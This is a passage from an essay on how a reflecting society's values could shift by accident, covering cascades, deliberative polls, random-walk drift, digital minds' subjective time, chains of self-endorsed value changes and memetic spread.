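In a second experiment with 2,310 people, participants first chose an explanation for their party's likely position and predicted that position for a chance to win $100. Early answers then mattered less. The views of uninfluenced people became the better predictor of the outcome, with a correlation of 0.69 versus 0.42 for the first ten people to answer. Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks drew attention to the content of the statements. If so, a council could reduce the influence of its first speakers by having everyone think about the merits before hearing who supports what.

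It is less clear whether early accidents last. Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the music data and found that the worlds with social influence were moving towards the world without it. Macy and colleagues found no such movement, but they had designed their experiment to prevent it. Participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a few dissenters usually did not change what the next person saw. Macy and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because people usually know which party supports a policy but not how popular it is within each party. They accept that the worlds might have converged if the experiment had gone on indefinitely.

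The issues were also chosen because few people had opinions about them. The results are a reason to suspect that new moral questions, such as the moral status of an unfamiliar kind of mind, could be settled by accident. They are much weaker evidence about convictions people already hold firmly.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades organising discussions that seem to avoid these problems. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small mixed groups with trained moderators, and questions experts with opposing views. Participants fill in confidential questionnaires before and after, and the groups don't have to reach a verdict.

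In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend event called America in One Room. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026). The organisers surveyed the participants about a year later and found that they still voted differently from a control group. An online event on climate and energy in 2021 also moved many Republicans towards Democratic positions.

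One event could be a lucky exception. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for three problems across 21 deliberative polls: members of a group becoming more alike, groups moving towards the nearer extreme, and groups moving towards the views of their socially advantaged members. None of these happened routinely or strongly. Fishkin is one of the paper's authors, so it isn't an independent assessment of his method, but it covers far more groups than the Colorado experiment.

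Private ballots alone can't explain the difference, because the people in Colorado also gave their opinions anonymously and still became more extreme. Sunstein credits the setting of Fishkin's polls, where participants receive materials with competing claims on each issue. In the example of the two committees, either balanced materials or a mixed group would have given everyone the missing arguments. Moderators may help by drawing out people who would otherwise keep quiet.

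These features usually come together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. In a Finnish experiment that helps to separate them, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä put people with similar views on immigration into groups with moderators and background information. The groups opposed to immigration became more tolerant instead of more extreme. Mixed membership may therefore matter less than good information and rules for discussion.

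Deliberative polls are weaker evidence about *values*. According to Colorado Politics, many of the Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, but learned that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. They may have changed their minds about a policy without changing what they care about, like Fred when he hears about box B. A council that disagrees about whether hens matter at all may have no such fact to discover. Someone must also decide which materials are balanced, and a bias that all the organisers share would affect every group.

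### What time would fix

Cascades should weaken over a long reflection if people explain their votes and new evidence keeps arriving. A council with a thousand years to study crabs doesn't need to rely on its first two votes. But more time won't help if the councillors treat the question as closed, or if it is a question of value on which new evidence is unlikely to appear.

Whether group polarisation lasts depends on who keeps talking to whom. If the two committees in the example eventually meet and share their arguments, they return to 50%. But people can often choose their company, and those at 89% may find those at 11% unpleasant to talk to. If the committees split into separate communities, each could teach its children only its own arguments, and the gap would last.

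Preference falsification is the most likely of the three to get worse with time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity that comes from punishment or a wish to fit in becomes more robust the longer it continues, whereas a cascade stays fragile however many people join it. Kuran's model allows for sudden reversals, but only while enough people still privately disagree. A secret ballot could reveal doubts about fishing among the first generation of councillors. By the fifth generation, almost nobody would have any doubts, and the ballot would record a sincere consensus.

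## Value drift over centuries and subjective millennia

The council's doubts about fishing disappeared because people were afraid to voice them. Values can also change over generations when nobody is afraid and nobody wants the change.

Suppose a council's first members don't think it is cruel to keep a hen in a cage, but their successors three hundred years later do. The successors may have learned how caged hens behave when released. Reformers may have campaigned for a wider idea of cruelty. Or selection may have caused the change, for example if families who disapproved of cages had more children. The change is value drift if, instead of any of these, small differences in how each generation learned the word "cruelty" happened to add up to a ban on cages.

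An observer who saw only one council would struggle to tell these apart, but would find it easier with a hundred separate councils. A good argument, or a selective pressure that acted on all of them, would move most of them the same way. Drift would scatter them, with about as many becoming less concerned about cages as more concerned, so their average view would hardly move.

### A random walk

The simplest model of drift is a random walk. The council's view of hens is a point on a line, and in each generation it moves one step towards the hens or one step away, with equal probability.

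The steps partly cancel out. If the council is *x* steps from where it began, its next step takes it to *x* + 1 or *x* − 1. The squares of these are *x*² + 2*x* + 1 and *x*² − 2*x* + 1, which average *x*² + 1. So the squared distance grows by one per generation on average, and after *n* generations the typical distance is the square root of *n*. The council is typically about 10 steps from its starting point after a hundred generations, and about 100 steps after ten thousand.

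This is slow compared with the walkers in the earlier example, who set off in slightly different directions and kept going. Even a weak push in one direction eventually matters more than drift. If 55% of the steps go against the hens, the push moves the council one step every ten generations on average. After a hundred generations, the push and the drift have each moved the council about 10 steps, but after ten thousand, the push has moved it about 1,000 steps and the drift only about 100.

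A pull back towards the starting point limits drift. If human emotions about suffering draw each generation a tenth of the way back before it takes its random step, the typical distance from the start never rises above about 2.3 steps, however long the reflection lasts. How far values drift therefore depends greatly on whether anything anchors them, and digital minds might lack the anchors that humans have.

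Drift is also less likely to reverse by chance when many values are changing. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a line is certain to return to its starting point eventually. If each step instead changes one of three independent views, the chance of ever returning to the original combination is 34%, and it is lower with more views. A council that drifts on dozens of questions will probably never again hold the set of values it began with.

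### Neutral copying

The random walk represents the council as a single mind. A model that Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed for population genetics describes what happens when reflectors copy one another.

Suppose that some councillors think fish matter and the rest don't. In each round, every councillor adopts the view that a randomly chosen councillor held in the previous round. The copying is neutral, meaning that neither view is more attractive than the other, so on average a view's share stays the same from one round to the next. But in any given run, the share goes up or down a little each round by chance, until eventually everyone holds the same view. Since the average stays the same, a view's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so a view that starts with 30% of the council takes over in 30% of runs.

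The size of the group affects how long this takes. With *N* reflectors who start evenly divided, the average is about 1.4*N* rounds:

| | 100 reflectors | One million reflectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given view takes over | 50% | 50% |
| Typical change in its share in the first round | 5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Average time until everyone agrees | about 140 rounds | about 1.4 million rounds |
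| The same, with 25 years per round | about 3,500 years | about 35 million years |

The square-root rule explains the difference. A view has to gain 50 points to reach 100%. In the smaller group, that distance is ten typical changes, and a random walk takes roughly a hundred rounds to cover it. In the larger group, it is a thousand typical changes, which takes roughly a million rounds.

A larger group therefore keeps its disagreements for longer, but luck is just as likely to settle them in favour of the worse view. Size also slows drift only if members copy many different people. If a million people all copy a hundred members who are famous at the time, opinion shifts about as fast as in a council of 100.

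A council's size doesn't protect it against a steady supply of small errors either. Suppose one councillor in a thousand mislearns a value each round. A council of 100 produces one such error every ten rounds, and each error has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually spreading to everyone. A council of a million produces a thousand errors per round, each with a 1 in a million chance. Both councils acquire an error that will eventually spread to everyone about once every thousand rounds. The geneticist Motoo Kimura made the same argument about mutations in 1968.

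People are rarely neutral about whom they copy. If they are 1% more likely to copy someone who thinks fish don't matter, then in a group of 100 that starts evenly split, everyone ends up holding that view in about 73% of runs. In a group of a million, this is practically certain to happen, and within one or two thousand rounds. Luck affects large groups less, so a slight bias in whom people copy is more likely to decide the outcome. Whether this is good or bad depends on whether people tend to copy those with better arguments or those who are more entertaining.

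### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. In *World Value Drift*, Robin Hanson summarises an analysis of 40 of its questions, with answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries. Overall, the countries' values moved apart. The variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first survey and its most recent one, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

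Drift would also make countries move apart, but in unrelated directions. The seven questions with the largest increases all concern individual freedom, and on these the rich Western countries moved in the same direction while average views in Asia and Africa barely changed. Something seems to have pushed the Western countries that way, but wealth alone doesn't explain it well. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Canada and by 0.15 in Hong Kong.

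Drift remains possible, because these countries are not isolated from one another. If people in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands watch and copy one another, their agreement may reflect one random path rather than three, and we can't tell from a single path whether anything directed it. The survey is better evidence of how fast values can change. The share of Australians who valued obedience in children halved in about forty years, and ten thousand years of reflection would contain 250 periods of that length.

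### Do people expect their values to change?

People may expect little change in their own values. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Some then reported how they would have rated them ten years earlier, and others predicted how they would rate them ten years later. People predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life. The gap was smaller among older participants, but even those over 50 expected less change than people in their sixties remembered.

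The participants might have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers could check this for personality by comparing the answers with a separate survey that had tested 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. The remembered changes were about as large as the measured ones, and the predicted changes were smaller. The researchers had no such comparison for values.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, adds that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. In a random walk, the best guess about where the walker will be in ten years is where she is now, even though she will almost certainly be somewhere else. A person who predicts that their future ratings will match today's may be making the same sensible guess. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking another 1,163 people only how much they would change "as a person",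 and the gap remained. But they didn't repeat this test for values.

Later research partly supports the existence of the illusion. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* found that British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compared people's beliefs about change with data that followed individuals over time. It found that people nearly always underestimated changes in personality, but underestimated changes in health, leisure and identity less than half the time. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for personality and only suggestive for values. If the illusion extends to values, a councillor will tend to think her values have settled, and will see little risk in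 basing an irreversible choice on them.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks drift already threatens modern civilisation. In his account, societies used to improve their customs without understanding them, because groups with harmful customs tended to die out and groups with useful ones spread. This requires many different cultures and strong selection between them, and in *Our Big Oops* he argues that both have declined. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now hardly ever die, thanks to health, wealth and peace. Meanwhile, technology is changing people's circumstances faster than ever, and activists are changing norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last.

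Hanson uses "drift" in a broader sense than the one found in most models. He titled a September 2026 post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". By that standard, a campaign against cages counts as drift if societies that get the question wrong face no consequences. Its success would not be drift in the narrower sense, because the campaigners have a purpose.

In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he argues that people work out most of their choices from more abstract goals, and that culture supplies the most abstract ones. Someone planning a route can find out whether it gets her home quickly, but not whether her culture is right to value speed. Modern people are less willing to follow a ritual unless they see how it serves a deeper goal, so more of what they do depends on goals they can't test. A council that spent millennia revising its ultimate values would depend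 on such goals far more.

Hanson expects falling birth rates to shrink the population and stop innovation in 50 to 100 years, after which groups with many children, such as the Amish, would gradually repopulate the world. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with him, agrees that the dominant culture is badly adapted but doubts this forecast. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, said his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other scientific institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He also concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going. He doubted it would arrive in time, but progress in AI since then makes that doubt hard to sustain.

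Another objection is that it is unclear who should be worried. *Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace liberal Western culture, selection is working as it should. A commenter who appears to be Hanson accepts in reply that the complaint comes from inside the culture. He says people value things about their culture that would be lost with it, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. He adds that the fall of a global culture would do widespread damage.

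This reply is reasonable, but it means that stronger selection would not help the council answer its question. Selection favours cultures that survive and grow, and a culture with cheap eggs and vast hen farms may do both very well. Hanson's point about variety is more useful. If the whole world shares one culture, nobody can compare its path with others to see whether it has drifted. He calls the survey results "mildly good news" for this reason, although he thinks there is still far too little variety.

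### Subjective time

Centuries of drift might take only months if digital minds did the reflecting. A digital mind is a detailed copy of a human brain, or an AI, that runs on a computer, and a faster computer could run it faster. Subjective time is time from the mind's own point of view. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of copied brains, Hanson guesses that a typical copy would run about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, a subjective millennium would take one year, and the ten thousand years of debate that MacAskill imagined would take ten years.

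When a digital mind runs a thousand times faster than a human one, other people find its drift harder to notice and correct. If both minds take one random step per subjective year, the human moves one step in a calendar year, while the digital mind typically ends up about 32 steps from where it started. A hundred such digital minds that started evenly divided, with 25 subjective years per round of copying, would reach a consensus by chance in about three and a half calendar years.

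Fast minds would also get very little new information from the outside world. If biologists published one new study of crabs each month, a mind at this speed would wait 83 subjective years between studies. If a human colleague took a week to answer a letter, the mind would wait 19 subjective years for the reply. It would spend nearly all its time thinking alone or with other fast minds, with little new evidence to correct its views.

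Nobody knows what a mind would be like after a thousand years of experience. Hanson argues in the same book that minds become less flexible as they age. Older people are worse at learning unfamiliar skills, and large computer programs become harder to change as programmers adapt them to particular uses. He therefore expects copied brains to retire eventually and be replaced by younger copies. The opposite worry is that old minds would keep changing. If a councillor changes slightly every year and nothing reverses the changes, after a thousand years she may share little with the person who joined the council.

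The rigid mind resembles a Pólya urn, where the early draws matter most, and the wandering mind resembles a random walk, whose steps never get smaller. Quoidbach and colleagues found that older participants remembered and predicted less change in their values than younger ones, which gives the urn model some support. But the oldest participant was 68, so the study provides very little evidence about how values would change in people aged a thousand.

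A mind could also be rigid in some ways and drift in others. An old councillor who couldn't follow a new argument about hens might still gradually stop caring about the birds. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Hanson notes that firms, clubs and nations can outlive any member but often change their values greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it decays, and programmers change what it does.

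### Two copies of Claude

A small experiment shows what can happen when a mind mostly hears itself. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its AI model Claude Opus 4 describes 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, between two copies of the model with no task and almost no instructions. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness or the nature of existence. Most conversations went on to themes such as cosmic unity, with the copies often expressing gratitude and sometimes using Sanskrit words, and some ended in near silence. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests where the model had a specific task or role, including some harmful ones.

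Most of these conversations ended in the same place, whereas two hundred random walks would have ended in many different ones, so the conversations did not drift in the strict sense. The writer Scott Alexander suggested later that year that the model had a slight leaning towards spiritual subjects, and that each copy picked up the other's leaning and added to it. As in the random walk where 55% of steps went one way, a leaning too weak to notice in one reply can determine where a long conversation ends up.

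This example is very limited. The model is now well out of date, the conversations were short, and both speakers had the same leanings. Nothing new entered the discussion, and Anthropic recorded what the copies talked about, not whether they would have made different choices afterwards. A council of humans would be more varied and have something to argue about, which might not be true of a group of copies of one councillor.

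### How drift could end

In his essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the constant change in values so far is no reason to expect them to keep changing, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. Values have kept changing partly because people die and can't fully control what the next generation believes, and new technology could remove both limits.

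The first proposed way to end drift is immortality. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime might last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that immortality is far from enough, since people's values change during their lives. A thousand copies of Stalin with different jobs might come to disagree.

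Designing successors would address a different source of change, errors in copying values from one generation to the next. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator who could choose his subjects' preferences would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely approve of him. Even without a dictator, a society might lose a source of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral views improve in the same way, people who design their successors to agree with them will stop the improvement.

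Self-modification could keep a single mind's values constant by eliminating random changes to them. This answers much of Hanson's objection, since an immortal ruler could edit himself so that he never changed his mind. He might do this by accident. MacAskill gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that preference. He then has no motive to undo the choice.

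None of these technologies needs to work perfectly at first. A government that could secure its power for ten years might use them to find a way to secure it for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

If the council had drifted for two thousand years before its members learned to edit themselves, stopping the drift that way would make permanent whatever view of hens they held at that point. Storing earlier versions of their minds would at least let them return to an earlier view.

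### Is drift anything to regret?

Some people think drift is harmless. Present values also came about by accident, so it seems arbitrary to protect them from further accidents. And the councillors of the distant future will be content with their values, just as people today are content with theirs.

If an accidental origin made a value not worth keeping, no value would be worth keeping, including the ones that drift would produce, because every value has causes that could have been different. A councillor who learns that she cares about hens only because she grew up near a farm doesn't usually stop caring about them.

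A better defence is that present values may be bad. If the council is badly wrong about hens, even a random change might be an improvement. Any single step might bring the council closer to the right answer, but the earlier calculation also applies to its distance from that answer. Wherever the council begins, each random step adds one to the square of that distance on average. Drift might still help if the councillors could recognise better views when they reached them and stay there, but then judgment would be guiding the change.

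A subjectivist may reply that there is no right answer for values to drift away from, and that each generation should live by its own values. This seems right for many things, such as gradual changes in how people celebrate the new year. But the long reflection is supposed to settle irreversible choices, and if values drift, the result depends on when people decide to stop. In its five-thousandth year, a council might vote to fill other planets with hen farms, and in its six-thousandth, it might vote to leave them empty, although it had learned nothing in between. Its members could think both sets of values were equally good and still see no reason for the choice to depend on the date of the vote.

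## When each step is endorsed but the result is not

Drift changes people's values without anyone deciding to change them. People might also approve every change to their values before making it and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined this happening to him in *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), an objection to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He has full control over his own motives, and a series of selves make use of it:

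1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and increases his concern for animals.
3. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and decides to care equally about every creature that can feel.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody can say exactly which creatures can feel, so he extends his concern to all living things.
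5. Armstrong 5 notices that the line between living and non-living things is blurred too, as viruses show. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 concludes that there is beauty in everything, and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to end all life and keep the remaining objects in permanent stasis.

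Each version of Armstrong approves of the next, but the first would be appalled by the seventh. Armstrong claims only that something like this is possible. He would trust the person he wants to be to do the right things, but he wouldn't trust that person to want to become the right person in turn.

### Why approval does not carry along a chain

If people accept small departures from their own values and reject large ones, person A can approve of B's values, and B of C's, although A would never approve of C's. Similarly, if Ann lives within a mile of Bob and Bob lives within a mile of Carl, Ann and Carl may live nearly two miles apart.

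The first self in a chain may also disapprove of the last because the standard of approval changes along the way. Armstrong 1 approves of Armstrong 2 for being kinder. Armstrong 4 wants to change because he dislikes arbitrary boundaries, which has little to do with kindness. Each self judges the next by his own values, and by the end nobody is applying Armstrong 1's standard. This could happen in two large steps as easily as in seven small ones.

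Armstrong imagines a critic saying that Armstrong 7's values deserve respect because he would reach them by the path he wanted to follow. He replies that now he knows where the path leads, he should change it, though he isn't sure whether to give up on altruism, on learning more or on altering his motives. This is a good answer for anyone who can see in advance where the path ends. He also argues that values gain no authority from developing out of his current ones, since torture could make him accept any values. That comparison is weaker, because he would not have approved of the torture.

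### Gandhi's pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander describes a chain with countable steps. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. Someone then offers him the same amount to take a pill that removes only 1% of his reluctance to murder. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again.

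Suppose Gandhi is offered $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill removes 1% of his original reluctance to murder. He might be willing to take five, which would leave him with 95% of that reluctance and $5 million. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. If he keeps accepting five-point drops, then after 20 rounds he has $100 million and no reluctance to murder.

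Each of these Gandhis could be choosing sensibly by his own standards. Suppose each counts $1 million as one unit of good and a drop of *d* points from his present level as a loss of *d*²/10 units. Five pills are then worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 units to the first Gandhi, and a sixth would reduce the total to 2.4, so he plans to stop at five. The next Gandhi measures the drop from 95%, so another five pills also look like a gain of 2.5 units to him.

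| Pills taken | Value to the original Gandhi | Sum of the gains each Gandhi expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | −20 | 10 |
| 100 | −900 | 50 |

Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but Alexander thinks it would be odd to turn down a million dollars for such a tiny change. He suggests that Gandhi swear an oath to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a point because it stands out. Five may be an arbitrary limit, but Gandhi's oath makes it stand out from the others.

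The 95% Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90%, but he has a reason not to if he realises that a man who breaks this oath will probably break the next one. By his own count, taking all 95 remaining pills would be worth about −808 units. Alexander gives the similar example of someone who has promised himself he would stop playing a computer game at midnight. Ten more minutes always seem harmless, but he can make himself stop if he sees the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing all night. This reason disappears further down the slope. A Gandhi at 10% would value the last ten pills at 10 − 10 = 0 and have no reason to refuse them, so the fence has to be near the top.

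A fence suits Gandhi because he knows the pills make him worse and takes them only for the money. Armstrong believes each change makes him better, so he could stop only by refusing what looks to him like moral progress.

### The young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He then asks her to promise that she never will, even if he asks her to, and to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

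This case raises the same question of whether the first self's rejection of the last self should outweigh the last self's own view. It differs from a chain of endorsed changes because nobody approved of the fading of his ideals.

If he had made her promise never to give him cigarettes, she could ignore his later pleas because addiction clouds judgment. But the middle-aged landowner's judgment is clear, and most people think that someone of sound mind can release others from promises made to him. Parfit explains that she may still feel bound because she made the promise to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists. If we promised someone who has since died that we would help their children, no one can release us, and she may see her promise in the same way.

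Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's plan. If the landowner is a different self, the estates are his, and the young man had no right to give them away. The wife has also aged about twenty years, so she may be a new self who promised nothing. Beck adds that she may no longer be his wife, since her marriage vow was to the young man and ended with him. The objection about ownership is even stronger for a council, because founders who permanently banned hen farms on other planets would be binding people who really are different from them.

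Other philosophers would give the young man less authority. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that a person has practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent as whoever will occupy her body in future, even if Parfit is right that no deep fact makes them identical. On that view, the landowner can probably release his wife, because the promise was made to him. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, treats a person making a decision as a collective of selves, such as a man who would rather be childless and the contented father he becomes after adopting. Neither the young man nor the landowner would then have a veto, but someone would have to decide how to weigh them. If the young man's ideals last five years and the landowner's outlook lasts forty, weighting them by time would give the landowner eight times as much influence.

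### Which self is wrong?

Several readers of Armstrong's essay thought one of his seven steps must contain a mistake, and that he should find it and stop there, but they disagreed about which step. One reader blamed the first, because "more altruism" could mean many different things, and another blamed the last. A third pointed out that Armstrong 5 reasons in a circle, since valuing everything worthwhile just means valuing everything valuable. The argument from blurred boundaries is probably the worst mistake. Dusk blurs the line between day and night, but it is still light at noon. Similarly, uncertainty about whether insects can feel is no reason to think rocks can.

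Stating a general rule that would catch such mistakes in advance is harder. One commenter imagined an AI asking Armstrong for the rule that forbids the first bad step. In this exchange, Armstrong admits that he isn't clever enough to say and asks the AI to make him a little smarter, but the AI then asks him for the rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

Some chains of endorsed steps may contain no obvious mistake. Suppose the council's founders want to end the suffering of hens on farms. Their successors see no reason why suffering should matter less in the wild. The next generation finds good evidence that insects feel pain and includes them. A fourth generation calculates that most wild animals die young and painfully, and votes to leave every other planet lifeless and to end life on this one. The founders would be horrified, yet each generation only followed the evidence or dropped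 a distinction it couldn't defend.

Perhaps the founders are wrong. A commenter compared Armstrong to a white man in the 18th century who opposes rights for black people because women would get them next. The man may be right about what would follow, but his values are at fault. Another reader argued that Armstrong 1 should not reject the final conclusion until he has followed the arguments, because his own values may have implications he hasn't noticed. A third mentioned children who learn that adults care more about work and less about play, and see growing up as a problem to solve.

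These examples show that the first self's horror doesn't prove the last self wrong, but they are much weaker evidence that the last self is right. We side with the later view about women's rights because we already hold it, and Armstrong 7 could just as confidently say that people were morally worse when they let animals damage rocks.

Another suggestion was to have Armstrong 1 argue directly with Armstrong 7, and to accept the new values only if Armstrong 1 is convinced. This would test whether Armstrong 1 approves of Armstrong 7's values, which the chain of endorsements does not establish. But someone would have to distinguish good arguments from hypnosis and clever manipulation, and Armstrong 1 might be unable to follow the good arguments.

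### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith (2021) takes that last difficulty to an extreme in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. They are computing something that ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz. When ordinary Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

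Ordinary Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He can see for himself why the puppies would be good, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be an enormous mistake. By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He still has to decide whether that process would make him wiser or turn him into someone else.

On a moral realist view, galaxy Joe may have discovered a truth that ordinary Joe cannot grasp, but ordinary Joe has no way to check. A subjectivist who appeals to idealised values might say that galaxy Joe's preferences determine what is valuable for Joe. That is true only if the process idealised him. Galaxy Joe's own approval of the process is poor evidence that it did, since a man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might also be grateful for the brainwashing.

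People can trust experts they don't understand by checking their results. A patient who knows no anatomy, for example, can find out how many of a surgeon's other patients survived. Galaxy Joe could earn trust about facts by making predictions that come true. But even a perfect record of predictions wouldn't show that he still cares about what Joe cares about.

Carlsmith trusts his imagined descendants at first but becomes less confident as they grow stranger. Eventually, he thinks, deciding whether to defer to them becomes more like creating his values than discovering them. He concludes that no hypothetical self can make the choice for him. If the choice were reversible, he could start with the puppies and keep listening to galaxy Joe, but a council about to settle other planets may have only one chance to choose.

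### Where the process stops

In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong returns to the problem and argues that if people keep revising their values until they no longer want to, the result may depend more on what makes them stop than on where they began. For example, the lotus-eaters of Greek legend eat a plant that leaves them too contented to want anything else. Digital minds that compete to be efficient might hand over more and more of their thinking until nobody is left to object. Both conditions are stable, but not necessarily good. Armstrong calls such stopping rules local because they depend only on the state people have reached, not on where they started or how they got there.

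A variation on the random walk shows that a stopping rule can determine the outcome. Suppose a council's concern for animals is a whole number from 0 to 10 that moves up or down by one at random in each generation, except that at 10 it can only fall. If it reaches 0, it stays there because nobody cares enough to raise the subject again. Every council eventually reaches 0, although no argument favoured indifference. This takes an average of 100 generations for a council that starts at 10 and 75 for one that starts at 5. An observer who saw a thousand councils reach the same view could mistake this for convergence on the truth.

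People can also end up far from where they started through steps that each benefit the person who takes them. Armstrong illustrates this with a game similar to economists' traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a whole number of euros from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets €2 extra and the other player loses €2. If the numbers are equal, there is no bonus or penalty. Both players start at 100. One drops to 99 and gets €101, leaving the other with €97. The other then drops to 98 and gets €100. They keep undercutting each other until both are at 0 and get nothing.

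This complicates the hope that reflection has a broad basin of attraction. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have started anywhere in the bowl. A commenter on the 2013 essay replied that any good process might have far fewer acceptable endpoints than starting points. That is fair, since pupils who correct their sums all end up with the same answers. But agreement between councils is reassuring only if they stopped because they had corrected their mistakes, which is not why the lotus-eaters stopped.

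Armstrong is also suspicious of some forms of moral realism. He treats reaching the moral truth as another local stopping rule, and he wants to know where a process that uses it would lead before he trusts it. A realist can answer that the truth is the right place to stop even if it looks terrible to us now. Armstrong replies that a good outcome should look tolerable to people today, even if parts of it seem strange.

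Armstrong therefore proposes a penalty for moving too far from the starting values. One reader objected that distant values needn't be bad. He wouldn't mind if his descendants lost interest in literature, democracy and even the human species, as long as they were happy and suffered little. Armstrong suggested measuring distance by how much worse the world would be, judged by the starting values, if someone with the new values controlled it. By this measure, a councillor who cares only about hens loses nothing if a successor cares about hens and fish, provided there are enough resources to protect both.

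The measure improves on counting every difference, but it still penalises real growth when that growth sets back the old values. Abolition took away much of what slave owners wanted, so by their standards it was a very large change. Another proposal, to allow only two or three steps of change, depends on how large a step is. The council has the same difficulty, because a limit strict enough to prevent the vote for lifeless planets might also have stopped the founders' ancestors, who thought of hens only as food, from coming to care about them.

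## Memetic selection and ideological capture

Armstrong's imagined selves examined each change in their values before making it. Most people are less deliberate and pick up many of their values from parents, friends and people they admire. Ideas that are easier to pick up can spread through a society even if nobody has carefully compared them with the alternatives.

### How an idea can win without being right

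Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that natural selection works on anything that gets copied, as long as the copies vary and some versions leave more copies than others. He thought this was true of genes and also of tunes, fashions and beliefs, which he called memes. A successful meme has to last, spread quickly and be copied fairly accurately. It doesn't have to be true, though that may help. Dawkins suggested that the idea of hell persists because of its psychological impact, and that blind faith survives because it discourages people from asking for evidence.

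Suppose 1% of a council believes that animals without language cannot suffer. The doctrine is easy to remember, and it reassures people who eat animal products. Each round of discussion increases the odds that any given councillor believes it by 5%. The odds start at 1 to 99 and must reach 99 to 1 for 99% of the council to believe the doctrine. That is an increase by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801, which takes about 190 rounds.

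| Growth in the odds per round | Rounds from 1% to 99% | With 25 years per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 920 | about 23,000 years |
| 5% | about 190 | about 4,700 years |
| 20% | about 50 | about 1,300 years |

The doctrine's truth affects this calculation only if it changes how often people adopt the doctrine or give it up. If the evidence favours the opposite view and raises its odds by 3% a round, the doctrine's odds still grow by about 2% a round (1.05 ÷ 1.03), and it becomes dominant after about 480 rounds. If the evidence raised the opposite view's odds by 6% a round, the doctrine would slowly die out.

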